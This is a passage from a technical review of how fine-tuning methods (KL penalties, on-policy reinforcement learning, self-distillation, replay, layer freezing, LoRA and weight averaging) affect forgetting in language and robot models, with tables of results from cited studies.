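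These are correlations, and a high learning rate could increase both KL divergence and forgetting without one causing the other. A further experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues is better evidence because they chose the distance deliberately. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, assigns 18% probability to each of the five even labels and 10% in total to the odd labels. All the options below are perfectly accurate.

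| New behaviour | KL(new ‖ old) |
|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 1.71 |
| Answers 0 or 4, half the time each | 1.02 |
| Gives each even label 20% | 0.11 |

For every image, they calculated the correct labelling closest to the starting network, like the last row here, and used it as the training data for SFT. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. At least in this toy task, then, the usual demonstrations are harmful because they are far from what the model would have done, not because imitation is harmful in itself. Nobody can calculate the oracle for a chat model, since that would mean listing every acceptable reply.

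### Why a model's own samples lead to nearby solutions

The simplest on-policy method samples replies from the model, throws away the wrong ones and trains on the rest. If the model gives reply y with probability p(y), and a correct reply of any kind with probability p(S), the surviving replies follow

q(y) = p(y) / p(S) for correct replies, and 0 for wrong ones

No other distribution that is always correct is as close to the model. For any such distribution q′,

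KL(q′ ‖ p) = KL(q′ ‖ q) − ln p(S)

The last term is the same for all of them, and the first is zero only when q′ equals q. As an illustration, take a prompt with four possible replies:

| Reply | Before training | After keeping only correct replies | After imitating an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 30% | 74.8% | 0% |
| B (correct) | 10% | 24.9% | 0% |
| C (wrong) | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |
| D (correct) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 100% |
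| KL(new ‖ old) | | 0.91 | 6.91 |

The expert happens to prefer reply D, which the model almost never gives. Imitating the expert moves the model more than seven times as far, for no gain in accuracy.

Training then fits the model to q, and the next batch of samples comes from the updated model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. The optimum of the penalised objective approaches the same policy as β shrinks towards zero, because exp(r/β) then eliminates the wrong replies and leaves the relative odds of the correct ones unchanged. The starting model therefore still acts as a prior, although it isn't in the loss.

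The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies, which a neural network doesn't provide, and that each fit is nearly complete. Real training takes small gradient steps, which tend to favour whichever correct reply is already more common, as happened in GX-Chen and colleagues' 1-or-2 task. In this example, settling on reply A alone would give a KL divergence of 1.20, which is above the minimum but still far below the divergence for the expert's answer.

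Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it usually learns from wrong replies, by making them less likely. To separate this from the effect of sampling, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Learns from correct and wrong replies | Learns from correct replies only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Replies from other models | SimPO | SFT |

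The two methods in the top row forgot little and stayed closer to the starting model. SimPO behaved much like SFT. Learning from mistakes therefore made little difference, though the comparison covered only one task and one model.

### Competing explanations

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also credit the model's own data. They trained four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. For SFT, a 70-billion-weight Llama model supplied correct answers. Each cell below shows how many points the 8-billion-weight Llama gained on the target task, then how many it lost on average on the other tasks. A negative loss is an improvement.

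| Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |

Chat ability followed the same pattern. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model's win rate fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on the number puzzles, but was 42.0% after GRPO. Removing the KL penalty (β = 0.05) from GRPO made little difference to the trade-off, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval.

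They also ran SFT on correct answers sampled from the starting model, which are samples from q. Under the theory, the model should hardly have moved. Yet after training on MMLU this way, the smallest Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost with the larger model's answers. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3, against 4.1 with GRPO. A likely reason is that training hard on a fixed set of answers makes a model put nearly all its probability on those particular answers, which takes it well past q. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned less. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting, and it takes less compute than sampling at every step.

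Chen and colleagues also tested KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. Across their two smallest models, the correlation was only 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). For each model and task, GRPO had both the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting, so KL divergence did identify the method that forgot least. But the values don't transfer between tasks, and no single KL threshold would have separated the safe runs from the harmful ones. The smallest Llama forgot nothing after GRPO on the number puzzles, with a KL divergence of 70.6, while the smallest Qwen lost 14 points after SFT on its own MMLU answers, with a KL divergence of 3.0.

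Chen and colleagues base their explanation for the advantage of on-policy data on a simulation with bell curves. As Lambert notes, SFT minimises forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. When the simulated model had a single bell curve to cover both old and new behaviour, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting. When it had two curves, reverse KL moved one to the new target and left the other in place, while forward KL took probability away from the old behaviour. They argue that a language model is more like the second case because it has many separate behaviours. When the new target was further away, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

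Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, give a different reason. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a chat model with 7 billion weights that can read images, on seven question-answering tasks in a row. By the end, the model had lost an average of 10.4 points from its best score on each task when trained with SFT, and 2.3 when trained with GRPO. But it learned some tasks much less well with GRPO, finishing at 41.3% on questions about pathology images, compared with 62.2% with SFT.

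Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to which prompts update the model. If GRPO's sampled replies to a prompt are all correct or all incorrect, every advantage is zero and the prompt doesn't update the model. SFT pushes the model towards the demonstration on every prompt, even if the model already answers correctly or can't learn the answer.

Other results count against half of this account. 1–0 Reinforce keeps training on prompts where every reply is correct, and it forgot about as little as GRPO. The other half concerns prompts where every reply is wrong. For those, the two explanations are nearly the same, because a model that learns only from its own correct replies learns nothing when it has none. When Lai and colleagues removed these prompts before training, average forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5. Removing them should have made little difference if they contributed no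 updates, and should have reduced forgetting if they contributed harmful noise.

Average accuracy on the seven tasks was 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it, so the penalty was not what preserved performance. But it had some benefits that the task scores don't show. Without it, training became unstable on the last three tasks and had to be restarted several times from earlier checkpoints. The unpenalised model also did worse on POPE, which tests whether a model describes objects that aren't in the picture. When it reasoned before answering, it scored 74.2%, compared with 88.5% for the penalised model and 86.6% at the start.

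### Newer tests find more forgetting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspect that earlier experiments were too easy. Lai and colleagues' datasets were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. Luo and colleagues chose five recent image-reasoning tasks on which the starting model did poorly, including navigation and questions about medical textbooks, and trained Qwen3-VL on them in sequence. These are the results for the version with 4 billion weights:

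| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO without the penalty. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than SFT, but it lost 11 to 14 points without a penalty. Luo and colleagues conclude from three model sizes that the penalty consistently limits learning without reliably improving retention. At this size, though, the penalty seems worthwhile, since it reduces learning by 0.7 points and raises the final average by 3.7.

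They blame the fact that the usual penalty compares the models only on the new task's prompts. If the reward on an old task varies by at most B and replies have at most H tokens, they prove that

loss on the old task ≤ B · √( (H/2) · D )

where D is the average KL(old ‖ new) per token, measured on the old task's prompts and the old model's replies. For replies of 1,000 tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a loss under 10 points requires D to be below 0.00002. The bound is too loose to use as a target, but it does identify the relevant quantity. KL divergence on new prompts can predict forgetting only as far as changes on new and old prompts go together.

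Large losses on individual benchmarks may also not show up in the average score. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL at three sizes on one task at a time. After GRPO on the medical questions, the smallest model answered 99.8% of them correctly but had lost 67% of its starting score on its worst-hit benchmark. Counting objects in pictures was among the abilities that collapsed. Average scores hardly moved because mathematics and reasoning improved in the same runs. Adding a KL penalty on the new prompts didn't prevent this, and in the worst case a penalised model lost 36% on one benchmark.

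Kumar and colleagues got much better results by penalising departures from the frozen starting model on sequences of random tokens. This method also measures distance differently. With it, no Qwen3-VL model lost more than 9.1% on any of the ten benchmarks. They found far less forgetting in four text-only models, so the case for unpenalised reinforcement learning remains stronger for ordinary chat models than for models that read images. That case is weakened because Shenfeld and colleagues reported an average but not the worst benchmark.

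### Robots that learn one task after another

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, tested vision-language-action models on long sequences of tasks. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on one simulated task after another with GRPO and LoRA, and used no other method to prevent forgetting. They also tried seven alternatives, including elastic weight consolidation (EWC), replay, and training on all tasks at once.

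| Set of tasks | Success, plain sequence | Success, EWC | Success, all tasks at once | Points forgotten, plain sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 66.1% | 85.8% | 0.3 |
| Object | 93.2% | 82.6% | 95.7% | 1.0 |
| Long-horizon | 89.8% | 86.6% | 90.5% | −2.4 |

Forgetting stayed below 2 points in these tests and in others with different cameras, lighting, task orders and robot models. Because there was little forgetting to prevent, EWC mainly hindered new learning, as did lowering the learning rates for some layers and averaging old and new weights. Storing expert demonstrations for replay brought no benefit. A sequence of 30 tasks also caused little forgetting.

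This result depended on more than on-policy data. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with SFT on the spatial tasks, forgetting rose to 78.7 points. It rose to 40.9 when they kept reinforcement learning but trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and to 11.4 with a much smaller network, which learned little to begin with. The result without LoRA is puzzling, since Lai and colleagues trained every weight and saw little forgetting. Full fine-tuning changed the weights about nine times as much as LoRA by one measure, so a lower learning rate might have reduced the forgetting.

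The robot results only partly apply to chat models. The starting model already succeeded 56% to 83% of the time on the training tasks, so it had plenty of correct attempts to learn from. Each task also had its own instruction, so learning to move a bowl never required the robot to change how it responded to an earlier instruction. A lab that wants its chat model to flatter users less, however, has to change how the model answers prompts it already answers fluently.

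### On-policy distillation and self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and developers often have only demonstrations. On-policy distillation can use a teacher model instead of a reward. The student generates a reply, then trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token in it. Unlike in SFT, the student learns what to do in situations that its own outputs lead to. Feedback on every token is also much richer than a single reward for the whole reply.

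This normally requires a better model as the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes two methods that avoid this requirement by using the same model as both teacher and student and giving the teacher extra information. That information is the correct answer to a problem in on-policy self-distillation, and a demonstration in self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which is aimed at continual learning.

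Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed SDFT. Their prompt for the teacher contains the question and an expert's response, and asks for a response of its own. For a question x and demonstration c, the student minimises

KL( π(y | x) ‖ π(y | x, c) )

over replies y that it samples without seeing c. By default, the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so this is another kind of moving reference.

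The method is closely related to reinforcement learning with a penalty. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy under the penalty shows that the reward equals β times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the current policy, plus a constant. If the teacher, a model that has seen a demonstration, behaves roughly like the optimal policy, its log-ratio to the student, which is the current policy, can serve as the reward. The training signal for each token is then how much seeing the demonstration changes that token's log-probability.

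On the tool-use task, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights got 42% of examples right unaided and 100% with the relevant demonstration in its prompt. The prompted model, which served as the teacher, had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the base model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn, it retained each skill as it learned the next with SDFT, but with SFT its performance on each skill dropped as soon as training moved to another.

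*iSDFT* (2026) describes SDFT as a "maximum-plasticity choice" because SDFT treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution and trains the student to match them fully. The quality of the demonstrations therefore matters a great deal, since the student will learn to flatter if a demonstration leads the teacher to do so.

Self-distillation may also help with replies that the model almost never gives. The loss compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token at each position, including those the student didn't sample. Suppose the voice-cloning model begins a refusal 0.1% of the time, but 99% of the time after reading an example refusal. The student can learn from this difference at the first token, even if none of its sampled replies was a refusal.

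The size of the gradient then depends on the direction of the KL divergence. If the model can open only by refusing or complying, the gradient on the refusal's logit is 0.989 under forward KL and about 0.012 under reverse KL, some 86 times weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked better in practice, and the weaker gradient under reverse KL may be part of the reason. They tested SDFT on skills and new facts, so it is not yet known whether it can install a refusal.

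### Recipes with and without the penalty

GRPO originally included a KL penalty. According to Luo and colleagues, two later methods, DAPO and GSPO, omit it so that models can learn more. Dropping it also saves time. Kumar and colleagues report that GRPO with the penalty took 37% longer per step than GSPO.

Other developers kept a penalty for stability. NVIDIA's ProRL group used a very weak one and reset its reference during long runs. Lai and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their main experiments, and their restarts without the penalty suggest that training can go well for several tasks before a penalty is needed.

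### Distance still matters

*RL's Razor* mainly argues that models forget less when they stay closer to where they started. If that is right, it supports part of the case for a penalty, since a KL penalty directly discourages the model from moving away. On-policy training is another way to do this, and the toy experiment found a better one. A penalty may add little when the training method already keeps the model close.

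Whether a developer can safely drop the penalty depends on the reward. Shenfeld, Chen, Lai, Hu and their colleagues all used rewards that a program could check. With a reward of 0 or 1, the pressure to change disappears once the model is always right. With a learned reward model, the model being trained can nearly always find a reply that scores a little higher, so the pressure continues, and Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs kept drifting. The results on mathematics and robots therefore don't show that dropping the penalty is safe when training for conversational style.

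How close a trained model can stay to the starting model also depends on how often the starting model is already right. If it succeeds with probability p(S), the closest policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of −ln p(S) from it. That is 0.5 for a model that succeeds 60% of the time, but 6.9 for the lab with the voice-cloning problem, whose model refuses about one time in a thousand. The lab would also rarely sample a refusal to reward. It needs a large change on a narrow set of prompts. A curve fitted to mathematics and chemistry, where the model could already answer some of the questions, doesn't show how much such a change would disturb the model's other behavior.

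## The case for rehearsing old data, protecting weights and averaging models

A KL penalty on the new round's prompts is a poor fit for the voice-cloning lab because it resists the change on the few prompts that matter and affects the others only indirectly. A fourth group of researchers protects old behaviour more directly by showing the model old examples again, freezing some of its weights, or averaging its new weights with its old ones. Averaging still penalises a new reply for having once been rare, but replaying old examples and freezing weights do not.

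### Showing the model old examples again

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into the new round. For supervised fine-tuning, the loss becomes

L = E_new[ −log π(y | x) ] + λ · E_old[ −log π(y | x) ]

The first average is over the new examples and the second is over the old ones, and λ is the weight on the old examples. The simplest way to set λ is to choose the ratio of old to new data in each batch, so λ = 4 means four times as much old data as new.

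A model that minimises this loss gives each kind of reply as often as it appears in the data. Suppose the lab's mixture contains 90 refusals of voice-cloning requests and 10 old replies that fulfil them. The best fit is to refuse 90% of these requests, whether the starting model refused one in ten or one in a million, so somebody still has to find the ten old replies and remove them. Replay preserves bad habits as well as good ones, and a lab that replays all its old chat data will also train the model on the flattery in it.

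Replay can work with little old data, at least when the earlier rounds were small. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 2, a chat model with 9 billion weights, on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes Chinese stance detection, code completion and German text simplification. Each task has 5,000 examples. With no protection, the model's average score at the end was 0.379. Mixing in 2% of each earlier task's examples, or 100 per task, raised it to 0.534. Mixing in 10% raised it to 0.542, but the difference between 2% and 10% is small enough that it could be chance.

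Pretraining data is much harder to rehearse. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on human feedback, and the model lost some of its earlier abilities. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, and OpenAI tried replay as a remedy, as Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) recount in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. Lin and colleagues tested replay on OpenLLaMA, a model with 3 billion weights and public pretraining data. They replayed up to four times as much old text as new, which was still a small fraction of 1% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in pretraining. Replay preserved reading comprehension better than averaging the old and new weights, which needs no old data, but it preserved common sense and translation worse. They suspect that such a small sample leaves some abilities almost unrepresented.

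Riemer and colleagues tested a substitute for old data that developers could use when they have none. In the experiments on forgetting in Qwen 2.5 chat models, they also mixed in passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and trained the model to predict the next token in them. The table shows how many points the models then lost on general benchmarks, with and without a weak KL penalty.

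| Web passages per new example | Points lost, no penalty | Points lost, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

Replaying one passage per new example removed about two thirds of the forgetting and barely reduced the gain on the new task (2.4 points, against 2.5 without replay). Replaying more passages added little benefit. Each passage takes as much computation as a new example, so one per example doubles the computation for the round and seven multiply it by eight. A KL penalty needs fewer resources, especially with LoRA, because the frozen base model is already in memory. Replay and a weak penalty worked better together than either alone. With one passage per example and β = 0.01, forgetting disappeared, but the gain on the new task fell to 1.5 points.

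This is weaker evidence about conversational habits, because web pages contain few chatbot replies and most of the six benchmarks test knowledge, common sense or coding. Riemer and colleagues found that examples written by the model itself, a more obvious substitute for old chat data, were too repetitive to make a meaningful difference.

### Knowledge that survives forgetting

It is surprising that a hundred examples can preserve what a model learned from thousands. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) suggest an explanation. They argue that performance on a task depends both on what a model knows and on "task alignment", its ability to apply that knowledge to that type of task, and that later training can disrupt task alignment while leaving the knowledge in place. (The term is unrelated to alignment in the safety sense.) They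 reached this view partly because a Llama 2 chat model stopped refusing harmful requests after training on ten examples, then regained nearly all its refusals after training on ten others.

To test the idea, they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city. They pretrained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about them. The next round added 20,000 new people. Within its first 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

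They then took checkpoints saved along the way, retrained each one briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. If a checkpoint had lost the facts behind the second half, retraining on the first half couldn't restore them. Accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the model at the end of the round, so nearly all the facts were still there.

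The next table compares ways of protecting the old answers in the first place. Every method in it learned the new people almost perfectly.

| Method | Accuracy on old questions |
|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 13.5% |
| Replaying examples that the model generates | 18.9% |
| Freezing the lower layers | 44.2% |
| Replaying 20% of the old questions | 76.9% |
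| Replaying 50% of the old questions | 80.6% |

Freezing the lower layers quadrupled accuracy to 44% without any old data, though that is still less than half of the 96% that was recoverable. Zheng and colleagues found that the first 150 steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering round had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that round. The resulting shifts in the model's internal states began in the lower layers and built up toward the output, which is a reason to freeze those layers. EWC did badly partly because its importance scores hardly distinguished these layers from the others. The self-generated examples failed because the model fabricated nearly half of them.

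Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, ask where in a model forgetting happens. They test the model as it stands, train a new classifier on its frozen internal states, and measure how well those states separate the categories without any classifier. On sequences of five to 15 text-classification tasks, the model as it stood appeared to have forgotten severely. The new classifier recovered nearly all of the apparent loss in most cases, and the internal states had drifted moderately. The first test alone can't show whether a model has lost its knowledge or no longer uses it properly.

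They also retrained only the head, the final layer that turns a model's internal state into a score for each token. After plain sequential fine-tuning, this raised average accuracy from 11.1% to 74.7%, compared with 96.4% for training on all tasks at once. With three methods that use replay or distillation, accuracy rose from about 41% to between 94% and 96%. So those methods had preserved nearly all the useful information inside the model, even though it had answered most questions wrongly. Plain fine-tuning had damaged that information, mostly on particular benchmarks. On one set of questions about how people and things are related, retraining the head failed to recover about 44 points of accuracy.

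Kim and colleagues retrained the head before testing each task, using that task's own training data, so a developer couldn't recover this much in practice. When they retrained it only once, with about one stored example per category, accuracy rose by 23.8 points on average.

The two accounts are compatible, even though one traces the problem to the lowest layers and the other to the last layer. A new head can compensate for a shift that began anywhere below it, so the success of retraining the head doesn't show that the head caused the problem.

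### Freezing part of the model

Freezing lower layers works best when the new round of training resembles earlier ones. On TRACE, freezing the bottom three layers of a Llama 3 chat model raised its final score from 47.4 to 53.2. But when Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on a series of new facts in an unfamiliar question format, the same freeze reduced the share of facts it learned from 62.5% to 53.8%. Freezing nothing during the first task and a single layer afterward worked better, raising the share to 70.9%. Teaching a new tone or refusal rule is probably more like TRACE than like teaching new facts, because a chat model can already write plainly and refuse requests.

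In *HFT*, Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first reset half of the weights in the chat version of Llama 2 to their pretrained values. The resulting model regained much of the factual knowledge that chat training had suppressed and kept most of the new abilities. Their method, half fine-tuning (HFT), applies the same idea during training. Each round freezes a new random selection of about half of the weight matrices in each layer and trains the rest as usual.

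The figures below come from supervised fine-tuning of pretrained Llama 2 models on a large set of instructions. The general ability score is the average across six benchmarks, and the factual knowledge score is the average across three.

| Model | General ability | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, pretrained | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| After full fine-tuning | 41.0 | 14.7 |
| After half fine-tuning | 42.9 | 18.1 |
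| 13 billion weights, pretrained | 45.0 | 15.7 |
| After full fine-tuning | 47.2 | 4.9 |
| After half fine-tuning | 50.1 | 7.8 |

Half fine-tuning led to more learning and less forgetting, and it cut training time by about 30%. It needs no old data or importance scores, and Hui and colleagues report tolerable results whichever half they froze. The scores in the knowledge column may exaggerate the forgetting, however. Those tests accept only exact matches and give the model no sample answers, so a model that knows a fact but states it in a chatty sentence scores zero. The larger pretrained model also scored below the smaller one, which suggests that format affects these scores a good deal.

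The advantage shrank in preference training. With DPO, the 7-billion-weight model scored 41.7 on general ability after half fine-tuning and 41.9 after full fine-tuning, though half fine-tuning preserved slightly more knowledge (12.5 against 10.7). On TRACE, half fine-tuning raised the final score of the 7-billion-weight chat model from 45.7 to 51.3. Replaying 10% of the old data while training all the weights gave 54.3, and also freezing half the weights made no difference. For the 13-billion-weight model, combining the two methods raised the score to 57.4, from 54.7 with replay alone.

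### What LoRA limits

LoRA leaves the original weights frozen and only adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each weight matrix W, so it might seem to be the safest choice:

W′ = W + B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. This restricts the change to combinations of 32 patterns, but LoRA doesn't limit the size of the change, since the product B · A can still alter every entry of W by any amount.

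People usually summarize LoRA's effect with the title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Later results are less consistent. In the robot experiments by Hu and colleagues, models trained with a LoRA adapter forgot almost nothing, while fully fine-tuned models forgot a great deal. Hui and colleagues report the reverse for Llama 2 on TRACE. The 7-billion-weight chat model scored 6.4 after sequential LoRA training and 45.7 after full fine-tuning. With 13 billion weights, the scores were 26.5 and 49.0. Developers usually run LoRA at a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, which might explain some of the contradiction.

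Another part of the answer may be that LoRA protects a model's internal states more than its replies. On Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, Kim and colleagues measured how well a Llama model's internal states separated the kinds of question. Learning a task improved this separation by 2.7 points with LoRA and 6.1 with full fine-tuning, and later rounds of training reduced it by 1.9 and 3.7 points. LoRA therefore did learn less and forget less inside the model, but both methods lost more than 82 points when measured on the model's actual answers.

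The same trade-off appeared across the ten models in their main study. Training methods that preserved more old structure gained less new structure on every measure of separation they used, with an average correlation of −0.74. Kim and colleagues point out that some of this is arithmetic, because the score just after learning a task counts towards the gain and is also the starting point for measuring forgetting.

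A developer can also keep tasks separate with O-LoRA, which gives each task its own adapter and trains it in directions at right angles to the earlier ones. In the Gemma experiments of Ning and colleagues, O-LoRA had the best final score on TRACE, 0.627, but each task added an adapter of about 0.45 gigabytes. On a sequence of ten biomedical tasks, it learned less than any other method they tried.

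### Protecting features instead of weights

Freezing and EWC both protect weights, although most weights serve many purposes. Ning and colleagues instead protect features, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal state at one layer as a sum of a few active features from a dictionary of many thousands. A feature tends to respond to one concept, while a typical neuron in Gemma 2 involved between 500 and 1,350 of them.

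They measure the drift dᵢ of each feature, meaning the average change in its activity compared with a reference model, and impose two limits:

dᵢ ≤ ceiling, for features to preserve

dᵢ ≥ floor · mᵢ, for features that the new task uses

Here mᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how active feature i is on the new task. The floor is unusual because most methods in this field only discourage change, so a model can satisfy them perfectly by learning nothing. The floor rules that out, while the ordinary training loss determines the direction of the change.

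To turn these limits into a loss, Ning and colleagues attach a multiplier μ to each one. For the ceiling, let v = dᵢ − ceiling be the excess drift. Simply adding μ · v with a fixed μ would push drift towards zero even when it was within the limit. They let μ respond to the excess and charge a quadratic cost for it:

max over μ ≥ 0 of ( μ · v − a · μ² ) = max(0, v)² / (4a)

The best μ is v/(2a) if v is positive and zero otherwise. The penalty on a feature is therefore zero until the feature crosses the ceiling, and then grows rapidly. The floor works the same way for features that fall below it. If we set the ceiling to zero, drop the floor and measure drift in weights scaled by their importance, we get EWC.

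The method has a version that keeps no old data and a version that stores the model's internal states on 200 examples from each earlier task. These are the results for Gemma 2 on TRACE, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Average score just after learning each task | Average score at the end | Stored per earlier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.564 | 0.379 | nothing |
| EWC | 0.584 | 0.524 | 6.5 GB |
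| Replay of 2% | 0.577 | 0.534 | 100 examples |
| Replay of 10% | 0.576 | 0.542 | 500 examples |
| Features, no old data | 0.580 | 0.539 | 197 KB |
| Features, stored states | 0.570 | 0.559 | 1.4 GB |
| O-LoRA | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.45 GB |

The version without old data did about as well as replaying 100 examples per task, and its lead over EWC is within the variation between runs. It is attractive for a developer who can't keep any examples, but replay is much simpler for anyone who can keep 100 per task. The version with stored states did better, particularly on the biomedical tasks, where it scored 0.620 against 0.482 without protection.

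Most of the gain came from the ceiling. In single runs, the final score was 0.351 with neither limit, 0.385 with the floor alone, 0.480 with the ceiling alone and 0.538 with both. Oddly, adding the floor to the ceiling improved retention more than learning. The average score just after each task rose only from 0.577 to 0.592, while the share of it retained at the end rose from 84.5% to 90.8%. Ning and colleagues think the floor steers changes towards features that belong to the new task, and so away from those of other tasks.

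They also tested whether protecting features is more selective than protecting neurons. Protecting the neurons that mattered most to one task constrained a different task's features 91% to 96% as much as the first task's own. Protecting features reduced this to between 43% and 61%. That supports their explanation of why EWC struggles, but even when features are protected, a new task is still constrained considerably by protection meant for another task.

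The method increased the time per training step by 11% without stored states and by 33% with them. The larger obstacle is that it needs an autoencoder trained for the specific model. Public autoencoders exist for Gemma 2, but those for Llama 3.1 captured only about 57% of the variation in the model's internal states, so Ning and colleagues trained their own.

The version without old data also uses a fixed reference. It measures drift from the original model in every round, so a feature that an earlier round deliberately moved starts the next round partway to the ceiling on its drift, though the ceiling leaves some room for this. The version with stored states avoids the problem by comparing the model with its own state at the end of each earlier task.

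### Averaging old and new weights

The cheapest method of all starts after training has finished. A developer takes the old weights and the new ones and mixes them:

mixed weights = (1 − α) · old + α · new

Averaging the old and new weights needs no old data, no extra training and no storage beyond the old checkpoint. Each value of the mixing weight α gives a different balance between old and new behaviour, so a single training run provides many balances to choose from. With a KL penalty, each balance takes a separate run.

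Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. They had the model generate 32 replies to each prompt, then trained it on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Averaging the weights from before and after this training gave a better trade-off between reward and these abilities than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping, LoRA, distillation and pulling the weights back towards their old values. Averaging also beat a KL penalty in separate PPO runs.

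A refined version divides the network into three blocks of layers and gives each its own α. Lin and colleagues sample replies from the newly trained model and choose the three values that make those replies most probable, while keeping the average α fixed. They tested this on two versions of Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights already trained with DPO.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
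|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr β, averaged | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr Gemma, averaged | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

The gains are small, but all eight are in the same direction, including the win rates, where the newly trained model should have had the advantage. They used an average α of 0.2 here and recommend it in general. By their formula, that takes only a fifth of the weights from the new model, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that it does not reduce reward. They may have meant the reverse, so a developer would do better to try several values.

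How can a mixture beat both of its ingredients? Lin and colleagues explain it with a simplified one-layer classifier. Suppose each of two models relies on n features, of which they share s, and every feature fails with probability p. When the two tasks are similar, averaging improves accuracy, compared with averaging on unrelated tasks, by

F( √2 · (1 − p) · n / √(n + s) ) − F( (1 − p) · √n )

where F is a cumulative probability function that rises from 0 to 1. If the models share all their features, the two terms are equal and averaging gains nothing. If they share none, the value inside F grows by a factor of √2, just as averaging two independent measurements reduces the noise. With a bell curve for F and (1 − p)√n = 1, accuracy would go from 84% to 92%.

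A transformer is much more complex than a one-layer classifier, but if the argument still applies, averaging should help most in the lower layers. Those layers handle things like word meanings, which matter to both translation and polite conversation. Lin and colleagues tested this by averaging only the lowest eight of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, and the reward and the scores on the old tasks both improved.

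In *Soup to Go*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) average weights during training as well as at the end. At regular intervals, they replace the current weights with an equal mix of the current and old weights. They tested this on three language models trained on mathematics and then law. Without protection, training on law erased nearly all the gains in mathematics. Averaging four times during the law training preserved about as much of those gains as making mathematics 5% to 10% of the training data. Mixing the weights only once, at the end, did no better and often did worse, even when they varied the proportions.

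Replay still worked better in some cases, such as when a model that had learned mathematics and law was then trained on code. The best schedule for averaging also varied. For long sequences of image tasks, Kleiman and colleagues got better results by averaging only near the end of each task, because earlier averaging interrupted learning before the model had made much progress.

Their analysis also shows how close averaging comes to a familiar penalty. One training step with learning rate η and an L2 pull of strength λ towards the old weights gives

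new weights = (1 − ηλ) · current + ηλ · old − η · gradient

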